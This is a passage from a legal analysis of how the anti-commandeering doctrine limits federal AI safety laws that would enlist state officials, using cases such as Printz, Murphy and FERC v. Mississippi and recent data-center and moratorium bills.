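In the 1970s, the Environmental Protection Agency issued similar regulations, which required states to set up programs for testing and retrofitting cars to reduce pollution, and to create bus and carpool lanes. Three federal appeals courts ruled against the agency. Two held that Congress had not authorized the regulations, which let them avoid a serious constitutional question. The third held that the regulations were both unauthorized and unconstitutional. When the dispute reached the Supreme Court, the government withdrew some of the regulations and conceded that the others were invalid, so the Court never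 ruled on them.

A state that objected to the Commerce Department's regulation could argue both that Congress never authorized the department to give orders to state agencies and that the Constitution doesn't allow Congress to grant that power. Courts usually prefer to avoid constitutional questions when they can decide a case on other grounds, so if the statute is vague, a court might reject the regulation on the first argument alone.

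An executive order would be even weaker. A president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution to give a binding order, and the Commerce Clause gives power to Congress, not the President. The President can, however, direct federal officials. The December 2025 executive order on state AI laws directs the US attorney general to create a task force to challenge those laws in court, and the secretary of commerce to publish an evaluation of "onerous" ones, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). Neither instruction commandeers state officers, because both are addressed to federal officials.

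### Commands not to legislate

Congress also cannot avoid *Printz* by phrasing its order as a ban, such as "no state may permit a large developer to operate without a reviewed safety plan." That clause does not tell any state officer to review anything, but the Supreme Court ruled out this approach in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting.

The Professional and Amateur Sports Protection Act of 1992 made it unlawful for most states to "authorize" gambling on sports, but it did not make the gambling a federal crime. The US attorney general and the sports leagues could sue to stop violations. New Jersey wanted to help its struggling Atlantic City casinos, so it legalized sports betting in 2012, and the leagues sued and won. During that case, the federal government said that New Jersey was free to repeal its old gambling bans. In 2014 the state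 did so, but only for casinos and racetracks. The leagues won again in the lower courts, which treated this selective repeal as authorization.

At the Supreme Court, the leagues argued that Congress commandeers a state only when it requires the state to act, not when it forbids the state to act. Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, called this distinction "empty". He imagined Congress ordering states with legal sports betting to ban it and the other states to keep their bans. He saw no good reason to think the first order would intrude more on a state than the second, since Congress would be controlling a state legislature in both cases.

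Seven justices supported this part of the *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* decision, according to SCOTUSblog's case record. They included Stephen Breyer, who had dissented in *Printz*, and Elena Kagan, who joined the Court later. The anti-commandeering rule therefore has broader support than it did in 1997, when five justices voted for it.

Alito gave three reasons for the rule. Two of them, protecting liberty and letting voters see whom to blame, were already central to *New York* and *Printz*. The third was that Congress is under pressure to ask whether a program is worth the money when it has to fund the enforcement itself. Reimbursing the state attorneys general for reviewing safety plans would largely address the third reason but not the other two.

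Under this decision, the clause forbidding states to "permit" unreviewed developers is as invalid as the original order, and so is a clause forbidding California to repeal its own AI safety law. Congress can avoid the problem by regulating companies directly, with a rule such as "No large developer may operate without a published safety plan."

### Would the developer's duty survive?

If a court strikes down the order to the attorneys general, it must decide whether the rest of the sample statute can stand without it, a question lawyers call severability. The justices in *Printz* left that question open for the provisions on gun dealers. Under the test in *Murphy*, the remaining provisions stand unless it is "evident" that Congress would not have enacted them by themselves. Judges ask whether the law can still operate fully, and they may not rewrite it into something Congress did not seek.

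In *Murphy*, the Court struck down the whole gambling act. One provision barred private businesses from running sports betting, but only if they did so under state law. By itself, that provision would have made betting illegal under federal law in the states that had legalized it, while doing nothing in the states that had banned it. Alito did not believe Congress would have wanted such a "weird result". He also noted that the Congressional Budget Office had expected the act to cost the federal government nothing, which made sense only if nobody expected federal lawyers to pursue many bookmakers.

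Courts usually save more of a law than the Supreme Court did in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the case describes a strong, long-standing presumption in favor of severing the invalid part. Justice Breyer did not join the part of the decision that struck down the rest of the act, and Justice Ginsburg dissented from it. Justice Thomas joined the whole opinion but wrote separately of his "growing discomfort" with the Court's modern approach to severability, which he thought made judges guess what Congress would have wanted.

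The duty to publish a safety plan would probably survive. A company can publish its plan whether or not a state lawyer reads it, and the plan would still be useful to customers, journalists, investors and federal agencies.

The duty would be more vulnerable if Congress tied it closely to the state review. Suppose a developer may not release a model until an attorney general approves its plan. If attorneys general no longer have to review plans and some refuse, a developer may have nobody to approve its plan. Congress surely did not mean to ban new models permanently, but removing the approval step comes close to rewriting the law. A court might strike down the whole restriction on releases. The Brady Act's five-day waiting period was easier to separate from the police checks because it ended automatically if the police did not respond.

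If only state attorneys general can punish a developer that publishes nothing, a court that strikes down the order to state agencies would leave a duty that companies could ignore wherever the attorney general chose not to act. A budget estimate showing no federal enforcement costs would then count against the statute, as it did in *Murphy*. Congress could prevent most of these problems by adding a severability clause and a sentence that transfers the reviews to a federal office if a court releases the states from them.

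The district courts in the Brady Act cases left a voluntary system in place, and a court could do the same here by letting each attorney general decide whether to review plans. But state law might not allow attorneys general to volunteer. The sheriffs in *Printz* told the Supreme Court that state law prohibited them from taking on the federal checks, and the Court agreed that this was clearly true in Montana and arguably true in Arizona. Before volunteering, an attorney general would need to find authority in state law or ask the legislature for it.

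### Who could sue

An attorney general who received the order could challenge it in federal court, as Printz and Mack did, and so could the state. The court could declare the order invalid and forbid federal officials to enforce it. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), an injunction from a federal district court generally protects only the parties who sued. A win for Montana's attorney general would therefore not automatically release other states from the order, although a Supreme Court ruling would settle the question nationwide.

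Some attorneys general might welcome the order, in which case a developer might want to sue instead. *Bond v. United States* (2011) is the leading case on whether it could. Carol Anne Bond had put caustic chemicals on the mailbox and car door handle of a friend who was pregnant by Bond's husband. Federal prosecutors charged her under a law that implements the international chemical weapons treaty. Bond argued that the law intruded on powers reserved to the states. The appeals court refused to consider this argument because no state was a party to the case.

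The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Justice Kennedy wrote that federalism protects individuals as well as states. A person can therefore raise the objection if enforcing the law causes an injury that is "concrete, particular, and redressable". The Court held only that Bond could challenge the chemical weapons law and did not decide whether the law was valid.

A developer would have such an injury if an attorney general, acting on the federal order, sued it for penalties or made it change its plan. The state's willingness to obey would not necessarily defeat the claim, since O'Connor held in 1992 that state officials cannot waive these limits on Congress. Even if the developer won, the attorney general could voluntarily start the same review again if state law allowed it.

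A developer that objected only to the cost of publishing would have a much harder case. Congress can impose the duty to publish on the company directly, and releasing the attorneys general from their reviews would not save the company money unless the court also struck down that duty. The developer's right to challenge the order could therefore depend on whether the two provisions were severable. A member of the public whose only complaint was that Congress had exceeded its powers could not sue.

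### The proposed moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. Senator Ted Cruz's Senate version later tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a proposed compromise shortened it to five years (Alvarez, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, 2025). On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. The main constitutional question about the House version was whether it preempted state law, which Congress may do, or commanded the states, as the law in *Murphy* did.

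The sports leagues in *Murphy* had also defended their law as preemption. Alito replied that a preemption provision must rest on a power that the Constitution gives Congress, and must be best read as regulating private actors, either by restricting them or by giving them rights. A provision can meet the second requirement even if it is worded as a command to the states. The Airline Deregulation Act provided that no state could enforce a law relating to airlines' rates, routes or services, and Alito read it as giving airlines a right to operate subject only to federal constraints. The ban on states authorizing sports betting failed the second requirement because it neither gave private businesses a right to take bets nor forbade them to do so.

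Goodman (2025), in *House Moratorium on State AI Laws is Over-Broad, Unproductive, and Likely Unconstitutional*, argued that the AI moratorium was not preemption because Congress had not regulated AI itself, so there was no federal scheme to displace the state laws. She contrasted it with the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, a three-year ban on a well-defined set of taxes, and noted that some scholars doubt whether even that kind of ban is valid after *Murphy*. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, similarly warned that courts may be suspicious of "preemption without substitution". Swift and Whitford (2025), in *State lawmakers blast proposed US moratorium on AI enforcement*, reported that a group of Republican state lawmakers from six states also objected, saying the Senate version would violate the Tenth Amendment.

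On the other side, Farlow wrote in *HAL 9000 Among the Several States* that the Commerce Clause clearly allows a moratorium. That may well be right for most commercial AI, but it would show only that Congress has a relevant power, not that the moratorium regulated private actors.

In *Moratoria After Murphy*, Riggs argued that Congress can preempt state law without setting a federal standard by giving people a right not to be subject to a certain type of state law, although he thought that doing so broadly would be bad policy. Alito's test includes laws that confer rights, and a right does not need a regulatory program behind it. The Civil Rights Act of 1866, for example, gave citizens of every race the same right to make contracts without creating a scheme to govern those contracts. Riggs added that the Supreme Court has never struck down an express preemption clause because too little federal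 regulation accompanied it.

He also considered a moratorium that blocks only new laws. If California had already banned students from using AI to write essays, and Montana tried to pass the same ban after the moratorium began, only students in Montana would be free to use it. That is hard to describe as a national right to do anything in particular. Riggs replied that the airline law does not create a right to specific conduct either. Airlines have a right to be free of state laws about rates, routes and services, but they must still obey state laws against prostitution, for example, even though those laws limit the services they can offer. The House moratorium would have raised this problem less often, because it also suspended existing laws.

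Riggs has the better argument about laws that regulate private companies. A developer that could ignore a state's AI rules for ten years would have something that looks very much like a federal right, and *Murphy* does not explicitly require Congress to replace the rules it removes. But his reading would let Congress recast almost any ban on state regulation as a private right, so *Murphy* would mostly restrict laws that make states keep or adopt prohibitions, as the gambling act did. A court that found this limit on Congress too narrow could note that Alito described the airlines' right as subject to federal constraints, whereas the moratorium came with no new federal rules for AI.

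The critics are more convincing about laws that govern the state itself. Goodman cited a Texas bill requiring state agencies to disclose when people are interacting with AI, and Alvarez mentioned rules on how state judges use AI to draft opinions. If the moratorium covered these laws, as both writers believed, it would have stopped a state from instructing its own employees and given no private person an obvious right. That part of the moratorium probably would have been commandeering. Riggs suggested that Congress make all persons immune from civil liability under state AI laws passed after a certain date. This would avoid much of the problem because a state could still set rules for its own staff.

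Some later proposals have a stronger claim to be preemption because they would also regulate AI companies. The Great American AI Act would have displaced state laws on AI development for three years and created federal safety rules for developers, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The Senate draft that Stan described in September paired its override of state AI laws with a federal duty of care. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, either approach would give courts a federal rule to enforce against private companies in place of the state laws.

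## Requiring states to consider federal standards, or offering them a choice to regulate

Congress can also write the second clause of the sample statute so that a state may refuse to check the plans. The Supreme Court has upheld two ways of doing this. Congress may require a state agency to hold a proceeding on a federal standard, as long as the agency can reject the standard. Congress may also let each state choose between regulating by federal standards and leaving the field to federal regulators, an arrangement called conditional preemption. In both cases the Court relied on Congress's power to take over the whole field, so the clause's validity depends largely on what happens when a state declines.

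### The duty to consider

During the energy crisis of the 1970s, Congress wanted electric utilities to burn less oil and gas. It let state commissions keep setting the prices that most customers paid for power, but the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978 (PURPA) required each commission to consider a list of federal standards, such as charging more at busy times of day and ending discounts for the heaviest users. *Conscripting State Regulatory Authorities in a Federal Electric Rate Regulatory Scheme* (1983) counts twelve standards, which applied to utilities with retail sales above 500 million kilowatt-hours a year.

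For each standard, the commission had to hold a public hearing and publish written reasons if it rejected the standard. It had two years to take up the main rate standards and three to decide on them. According to the Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw, a commission that missed the deadline faced no penalty but had to consider the standards in its next rate case. Anyone could sue in state court to make the commission hold the hearing and reach a decision, but the commission could still reject every standard.

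Mississippi and its utility commission persuaded a federal district court that these duties were unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed in *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) v. Mississippi* (1982), with five justices upholding the duties in full.

Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for those five, acknowledged that the power to make basic policy decisions is close to the heart of what makes a state sovereign. But Congress could have displaced state regulation of private utilities entirely. It had done something milder, which was to let the states stay in the field if they considered the federal standards. The Environmental Law Reporter (1982) summarized the duties as "conditions on continued state regulation". A state that objected could stop regulating utilities. Blackmun admitted that few states could easily do that, but he did not think the difficulty changed the constitutional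 analysis. He accepted the required hearings and written reasons on the same ground. (He upheld another part of PURPA, on disputes between utilities and small power producers, by comparing the commissions to state courts.)

Justice O'Connor, joined by Chief Justice Burger and Justice Rehnquist, dissented from the ruling on the duty to consider. She wrote that state agencies are not "field offices of the national bureaucracy" and that Congress may not treat them as think tanks. She argued that a state's power to govern includes the power to decide which problems its officials work on. A commission has limited staff and hearing days, so considering a federal proposal takes time away from work the state may think more important. She also thought the choice Blackmun described was absurd, because no state could realistically abandon its utility customers. Justice Powell objected only to the federal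 procedures.

O'Connor was right that Mississippi had no realistic choice. If the state had closed its commission, no federal agency would have set retail prices, and local monopolies could have charged what they liked. Blackmun's reasoning works only if a legal right to stop regulating counts as a choice even when no state could sensibly use it.

Ten years later, in *New York*, O'Connor left the decision standing and said that in it Congress had not commanded any state to regulate. Scalia read it the same way in *Printz*. In *Murphy*, Alito called the duty to consider federal standards a "modest requirement", but noted that the Court had decided the case well before *New York* and *Printz*.

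### Would the case come out the same way today?

Requiring state utility commissioners to consider federal standards looks constitutionally doubtful under the reasoning of *Printz* alone. The commissioners are state officers, a hearing takes staff time, and Justice Scalia refused to weigh how small a federal task was.

The right to refuse still makes a difference. The sheriffs in *Printz* had to apply Congress's rule to actual gun buyers, whereas a commission can hold a hearing, reject the federal standard, and never apply it. The right to refuse also reduces the worry about misplaced blame, because voters who dislike a new electricity rate can fairly hold the commission responsible for not rejecting it.

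Lower courts have to follow *FERC v. Mississippi* until the Supreme Court overrules it, so a challenge to PURPA would almost certainly fail there. The Supreme Court would probably not overrule the decision either, since three later opinions explained it and none rejected it. Whether the Court would extend it to a new field is less certain. A majority that took O'Connor's dissent seriously could limit the decision to states that already regulate the activity and could realistically stop regulating it.

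### The Ratepayer Protection Act

PURPA's main list of rate standards has grown from six in 1978 to 21. The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, would add another, because voters worry that they will pay through their electricity bills for the wires and power plants that AI data centers need.

The U.S. House of Representatives committee text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9340* (2026), proposes a standard for new contracts and requests for service from data centers with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes. Under the standard, a utility's rates should recover from the data center the full extra cost of any upgrade needed to serve it, even if the data center later closes or cancels its contract. The data center should also put up money or a financial guarantee before the utility builds anything.

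State regulators would have one year from enactment to begin considering the standard or set a hearing date, and two years to decide. Utilities that state commissions do not control, such as many city-owned ones, would have the same duty and deadlines.

A state would be exempt for any utility to which it had already applied a comparable standard. It would also be exempt if its regulators had held a proceeding on such a standard or its legislature had voted on one. The text does not require the legislature to have approved the standard, so a state whose legislature had debated and rejected one would still be exempt.

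The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill in July, as Davidson (2026) reported in *House committee approves data center energy bill*. The vote was 52 to 0, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The committee had narrowed the definition of a large customer to data centers, and steelmakers and other heavy power users then dropped their objections. The full House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16.

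The bill then stalled in the Senate. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race, tried to pass it without a recorded vote, but Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026) reported on September 17 that the attempt had failed. On September 30 a vote to take up the bill failed 57 to 43 because it needed 60 votes. Four Democrats voted in favor.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the bill "toothless". Data centers should have to cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim", he said in a floor speech quoted in Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026). Martin Heinrich, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, also criticized its lack of enforcement. People with less at stake in the election also expected little from it. Allison Clements, a former FERC commissioner,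 thought the bill usefully signaled support for what states were already doing but would have limited direct effect. Analysts at ClearView Energy Partners expected it to "largely reinforce" a change already under way in the states, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

Schumer's description is fair. The bill is weak because state commissions can reject the federal pricing standard, but that freedom also makes it constitutional. If Congress changed "consider" to "adopt", commissions would have to put the standard into effect even if they disagreed with it, which is commandeering.

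Congress could go further by writing the pricing rule into federal law, applying it directly to utilities or data centers, and having a federal agency enforce it. *FERC v. Mississippi* confirms that Congress may take over the regulation of retail electricity sales. Heinrich had introduced a bill of this kind over the summer that would make large AI companies and other heavy users finance the grid equipment they need. H.R. 9340 could not constitutionally give orders to the states, but leaving retail prices to them was a political choice.

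By December, Congress had chosen a direct rule for part of the problem. Blum (2026) reported in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* on December 1 that Congress had approved the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which became law within days. As introduced, BAAJA required utilities to charge data centers more for using long-distance power lines and to use the extra money to lower charges for everyone else. Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA* that utilities could collect $55 billion from data centers this way, $35 billion more than under existing policy.

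That duty falls on utilities and their customers, so no state officer has to do anything. The bill also contained a "Ratepayer Protection Floor", a set of protections that Goggin and colleagues described as policies states could implement. In *BAAJA Is a Clean Energy Affordability Bill* (2026), supporters at the climate group Evergreen Action presented them as minimum safeguards, stronger than many states' current rules. The protections raise no commandeering problem as long as a state may decline to implement them.

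Congress may already be narrowing the direct rule. On December 3 the Senate passed a follow-up bill, S. 5848, that would exempt data centers used mainly for internet access or communications. Johnson (2026) reports in *Congress Is Fast-Tracking A New BAAJA Data-Center Loophole* that the environmental law group Earthjustice thinks the exemption might cover cloud companies and AI services such as ChatGPT. Johnson expected a House vote around December 8. H.R. 9340 will lapse in early January unless the Senate returns to it.

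### Making states consider reviewing AI safety plans

If modeled on PURPA, the sample statute might read: "Each state agency that regulates large AI developers shall hold a public hearing within one year on whether to review their safety plans. The agency shall decide within two years and publish its reasons, and it may decline to review the plans."

This would probably survive under *FERC v. Mississippi*. AI development is interstate commerce, so Congress could preempt state regulation of it. The clause applies only to states that have chosen to regulate developers, and a state that objects to the hearing can repeal its AI law, leaving only the federal duty to publish. Repeal would be much easier than abandoning electricity regulation would have been for Mississippi, because residents need electricity regulation every day, and most states have never had a frontier AI law.

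The clause would also accomplish little, because it would apply to states such as California and New York, which have already passed safety laws and need the least prompting from Congress.

Congress might therefore address "each state attorney general" instead, but that would be riskier. Blackmun noted that a state with no utility commission would not have to consider PURPA's standards. A state with no AI safety law is in much the same position, since it has no regulation for Congress to put a condition on. The government could reply that every attorney general enforces general consumer protection law, which covers AI companies too. But then a state could avoid the hearing only by no longer protecting consumers from those companies, and a court might well decide that this gives the state no real choice and that the law simply orders it to hold a hearing.

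Small changes in wording could weaken even the narrower version. The state could lose its right to say no if the agency had to adopt the federal review unless it proved the review unnecessary, or if a federal official could overrule an agency that gave poor reasons. The duty to consider would then become a duty to regulate. Fines for a late decision would raise a new question, because PURPA had none.

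### Conditional preemption

The Court approved a stronger method a year before the PURPA case, in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Association* (1981). The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 set national standards for strip mining coal. On steep slopes, for example, companies had to restore the land to roughly its original shape. A state that wanted to regulate its own mines could ask the Interior Department to approve a program that met those standards. If a state did not, the department would regulate the mines there itself.

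A group of coal companies sued, and Virginia joined them. A district court agreed that the law interfered with the state's traditional control over land use. The Supreme Court reversed without a dissent. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that if a state chose not to take part, "the full regulatory burden will be borne by the Federal Government". He therefore concluded that Congress had not commandeered anyone, and the later cases took the word "commandeer" from his opinion.

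Justice O'Connor thought the duty to consider federal standards went too far, but she accepted conditional preemption. In her PURPA dissent, she distinguished the mining law because a state could decline that program without giving up anything else, and federal inspectors would then do the work. In *New York*, she added that conditional preemption keeps officials accountable. If residents would rather spend their state's money on something else, they can leave a federal program to federal officials, who then pay for it and take the blame.

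States do use their right to decline. Tennessee gave up its coal program in 1984, and federal inspectors took over. About two dozen states run their own coal programs.

Congress used the same approach for workplace safety. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a state may enforce its own standards if the federal agency, OSHA, finds its plan at least as effective as the federal one. Twenty-one states and Puerto Rico have approved plans that cover private employers. The other 29 states leave private workplaces to OSHA, although six of them run plans for state and local government workers, whom OSHA does not cover. In *Gade v. National Solid Wastes Management Association* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state without an approved plan could not enforce its own rules on safety issues that a federal standard already covered.

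Far fewer states decline to enforce federal health insurance rules. Since 1996, Congress has let state insurance departments enforce federal rules on insurers, and federal officials enforce them where a state does not. When the main insurance rules of the Affordable Care Act took effect in 2014, five states left enforcement to the federal government: Alabama, Missouri, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming. Most states already had departments that examined insurers and would have been reluctant to share that authority with a federal agency.

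The federal government has not always been ready to enforce rules that states decline to adopt. In 1998, Congress's auditors looked at five states that had not passed laws matching the 1996 insurance rules. They found that the federal agency responsible for enforcing the rules there had little experience regulating insurers and too few staff. A state may decline to regulate, but its consumers are then protected only if Congress has funded federal enforcement.

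### The horseracing fees

A recent dispute involved who should collect the money that funds national horseracing regulation. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 put a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, in charge of national rules on doping and track safety, under Federal Trade Commission supervision. Each year the Authority calculates how much of its budget each state's racing industry should cover. A state's racing commission may collect the money and pass it on. If it refuses, the Authority bills the industry directly, and the state may not charge its own fees for doping control or track safety.

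Oklahoma and other challengers argued that this forced states to raise money for a federal program. The Sixth Circuit disagreed in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2023). Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton treated the arrangement as ordinary conditional preemption. Because Congress could make the industry pay the Authority directly and could displace state fees on the same subject, it could also offer states the option of collecting the money themselves.

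In June 2025 the Supreme Court vacated the Sixth Circuit's judgment and told the court to reconsider the case in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, a new decision on how far Congress may delegate its powers. A vacated judgment does not bind later courts. But the order concerned the powers Congress had given to a private body and cast no particular doubt on Sutton's reasoning about the fees. That reasoning follows closely from *Hodel* and is probably sound.

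### Offering states the review of safety plans

Congress could write the sample statute this way: "A state may review the safety plans of large developers headquartered there, under a program that the Commerce Department approves as meeting federal standards. If a state has no approved program, the department shall review the plans, and the state may not require its own review."

This is the safest version so far that could get states to review the plans. If a state declines, federal staff review them, and the state loses only the power to regulate something Congress could regulate alone.

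The reference to headquarters addresses a problem Congress did not face in the earlier programs, where a coal mine, factory or racetrack sat in one state. An AI developer sells access to the same model in all fifty. Assigning each developer to its headquarters state avoids duplicate reviews, but a few states would do nearly all the work, and California's decision whether to regulate would matter more than most of the others combined. That may be acceptable for checking plans, since California has the most reason to want the job. But it would do little to spread enforcement across the country, which was one of Congress's reasons for turning to the states.

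The clause also needs a working federal office to enforce it. Even a body as small as CAISI should be able to oversee a handful of frontier developers. But if Congress extended the duty to every hospital, bank and landlord that uses AI, and 29 states declined to regulate, as they have with private workplaces, the federal government would need a large inspection force.

If Congress promised federal review but never paid for it, states would face pressure to step in, because otherwise nobody would read the plans. Marshall's opinion in *Hodel* assumed that federal officials would carry the burden. But the majority in *FERC v. Mississippi* upheld PURPA although no federal agency was ready to replace the state commissions. A challenge based only on a lack of money would therefore probably fail, even though the policy would be bad.

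The offer is invalid if the alternative is something Congress cannot impose. For example, Congress might write: "Each state shall review the plans of large developers or compensate anyone injured by a model whose plan it did not review." Congress cannot order the review, and it cannot make a state pay for harm caused by a private company. The choice would fail for the same reason as the "take title" provision in *New York*. Congress could instead make the developer pay, so that a state that declined to review plans would not be liable.

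The outcome is harder to predict if the alternative is lawful but much broader than the task. Congress might provide that a state declining to review safety plans loses the power to regulate any use of AI, including in hiring, housing and medicine. Congress could probably preempt most state laws on those uses directly, and the Supreme Court accepted a threat to the whole field of utility regulation in *FERC v. Mississippi*. But a state would have to give up a great deal to avoid a fairly small job, and its lawyers would argue that it had no real choice. The Court has accepted that argument against some conditions on federal money but has not decided whether it also applies to threats of preemption, so a careful drafter would displace only state laws on safety plans.

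Congress could apply more pressure by barring large developers from selling access to their models in any state that has not reviewed their safety plans. *New York* offers real support for such a law, though the law may seem coercive because a state that did nothing would leave its residents without the most capable models. In upholding the limits on access to waste sites, O'Connor reasoned that the burden of a state's refusal fell on the businesses producing the waste and not on the state as a sovereign. The burden here would likewise fall on developers and their customers. A state agency that uses those models would lose them too, but as one customer among many.

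## Federal AI claims and duties in state courts

Congress can let injured people, instead of state agencies, enforce the sample statute by suing developers in state court. Requiring state judges to hear those suits is constitutional, even though, like the mandate in *Printz*, it is an order to state officers. It has been settled since 1947 that a state court may not refuse a federal claim if it would hear the same kind of claim under state law.

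### Why Congress can give orders to judges

The Supremacy Clause singles out state judges, providing that "the Judges in every State shall be bound" by federal law. In *Printz*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on this text and on two facts about courts at the founding.

The first was the Madisonian Compromise. The framers disagreed about whether the country needed lower federal courts, so the Constitution created only a Supreme Court and let Congress decide whether to add others. One court could not hear every federal case, so if Congress had created no lower courts, state courts would have had to hear the rest.

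The second was that judges were used to applying other governments' laws. A Pennsylvania court, for example, could hold a man who had moved there liable for injuring someone in Virginia. Justice Scalia wrote that courts, unlike legislatures and executives, "applied the law of other sovereigns all the time". He concluded that Congress could make state judges enforce federal law, but only on "matters appropriate for the judicial power". That limit is important for the more ambitious versions of the sample statute.

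Tweedy (2025) describes two scholars who think this reads too much into the Supremacy Clause. Evan Caminker argues that the clause may only be a rule for choosing between conflicting state and federal law, or may set a default duty, which Congress can remove, to hear federal claims. He also points out that *New York* (1992) was the first case in which the Court used the clause to distinguish judges from other state officers. Campbell argues that the clause determines which law a state court must follow if it takes a case, but does not require the court to take it.

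Campbell's reading of the words is reasonable, since a judge can be "bound" by a law without having to hear every claim under it. But his criticism would not help a state much, because he and Caminker think history also supports federal orders to state executives. The Court has repeated its view of judges several times since 1992, so lower courts have to follow it.

### Testa v. Katt

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Testa v. Katt* (1947). During the Second World War, Congress capped many prices and let overcharged buyers sue the seller for up to three times the overcharge, plus costs and a lawyer's fee, "in any court of competent jurisdiction". In 1944 Katt, who was in the car business in Providence, Rhode Island, sold Testa a car for $1,100, which was $210 over the cap.

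Testa sued in a state court and won triple damages. On appeal, a second state court retried the case and awarded only the overcharge and the lawyer's fee. Rhode Island's highest court then rejected the claim. It reasoned that the price law was penal, meaning its purpose was to punish. It also reasoned that no court has to enforce the penal laws of a foreign government, and it counted the United States as foreign for this purpose.

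The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Hugo Black assumed for the sake of argument that the law was penal, because he thought it made no difference. He reasoned that Rhode Island had wrongly treated Congress like the legislature of another country, when "the States of the Union constitute a nation".

Black relied on a 1912 case in which Connecticut's courts had refused to hear railroad workers' injury claims under a federal law because the law did not fit state policy. The Supreme Court held that a valid act of Congress sets policy for every state, and that Connecticut's judges had to respect it as if their own legislature had adopted it. Black concluded that Rhode Island's objection to penal claims was likewise not a "valid excuse" for refusing to hear them.

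The opinion ends with a narrower point that later cases have made important. Everyone agreed that Rhode Island's courts would have heard the same type of claim under state law, and those courts had already awarded double damages under the federal wage law. They therefore had "jurisdiction adequate and appropriate under established local law" and could not refuse to hear Testa's claim.

The government cited *Testa* in *Printz* to defend the Brady Act. Scalia found the case irrelevant, because a rule that state courts must apply federal law does not show that sheriffs must administer it.

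### What a state court may still refuse

States still decide what courts to have and which cases each hears. A small-claims court with a limit of $10,000 does not have to take a million-dollar suit against an AI developer. In *Howlett v. Rose* (1990), the Supreme Court said that the duty to respect federal law does not necessarily require a state to create a court for a federal claim. Congress therefore probably could not order each state to set up a special AI court.

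A state court may also apply its ordinary rules about who can sue there to federal claims. In *Douglas v. New York, New Haven & Hartford Railroad* (1929), a Connecticut man brought a federal claim in New York against a Connecticut railroad over an accident in Connecticut. New York law let judges turn away suits by nonresidents against out-of-state companies, whether the claim was state or federal, and the Supreme Court allowed them to turn away this one.

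The same goes for much of a court's procedure. *Johnson v. Fankell* (1997), decided less than three weeks before *Printz*, concerned a former state liquor store clerk in Idaho who sued the officials responsible for firing her. The officials claimed a federal immunity from the suit, and the trial judge rejected it. They wanted to appeal at once, as they could have in federal court, but Idaho generally allowed appeals only at the end of a case. The justices unanimously held that Idaho did not have to allow the immediate appeal.

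States lose when a state rule is really a way of rejecting the federal claim. In *Howlett*, a former student sued a Florida school board over a search of his car and his suspension. The state courts gave the board an immunity that federal law did not recognize, even though they heard similar suits under state law. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

*Haywood v. Drown* (2009) was a harder case. New York had closed its general trial courts to damages suits against prison officers under state or federal law, because legislators thought most of these suits were frivolous. A prisoner could instead sue the state in a special court, which offered no jury, punitive damages or award of lawyer's fees. Justice Stevens, writing for five justices, held that treating state and federal claims equally did not make the law valid. New York's trial courts heard the same federal claim against other officials,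 and the state could not close them to one group of cases because it disagreed with Congress about whether those cases were worthwhile. The four dissenters thought New York had a neutral rule about jurisdiction, of the kind the Court had always accepted.

Suppose a state wants to attract AI companies and bars its courts from hearing any damages suit against a developer, whether under state or federal law. Under *Haywood*, the ban would almost certainly not block a claim under the sample statute, because the same courts hear suits against drug companies and carmakers, and the state's only reason for refusing is that it does not want developers to pay damages. But all five justices in the *Haywood* majority have since left the Court, and a new majority could find the dissent more convincing. *Haywood*'s extension of the *Testa* rule is therefore much more likely to be overturned than the rule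 itself.

### Suits against the state itself

A state judge may have to hear a federal claim against a company but not the same claim against the state. In *Alden v. Maine* (1999), probation officers claimed Maine owed them overtime under federal wage law. They first sued in federal court, which dismissed the case after the Supreme Court ruled in 1996 that Congress generally cannot use its Article I powers to override a state's immunity from suit in federal court. The officers then sued in state court.

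They lost there too, and the Supreme Court ruled against them five to four. Justice Kennedy's opinion held that Congress cannot use its Article I powers to subject a state to private damages suits in its own courts unless the state consents. The ruling left *Testa* in place, so Maine's courts still had to hear federal claims against private employers, but they did not have to let individuals collect damages from Maine.

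This would matter for the *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill by Senators Dick Durbin (D-IL) and Josh Hawley (R-MO) that would let people sue the developers and deployers of AI systems that harm them. The bill defines a deployer as a person who uses or operates such a system, and a "person" includes "any government entity". Read literally, that covers a state benefits office with a faulty chatbot. *Alden* would still block a private suit for damages against the office unless the state had consented.

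The injured person could still sue the company that built the chatbot, or a city or county that uses one, because the state's immunity does not extend to them. The federal government can sue a state, so Congress could let the US attorney general bring the case.

### State agencies that decide disputes

Many disputes never reach a judge because a state agency hears them first. The Supreme Court addressed such agency hearings in a part of *FERC v. Mississippi* separate from the one that upheld state utility commissions' duty to consider federal standards.

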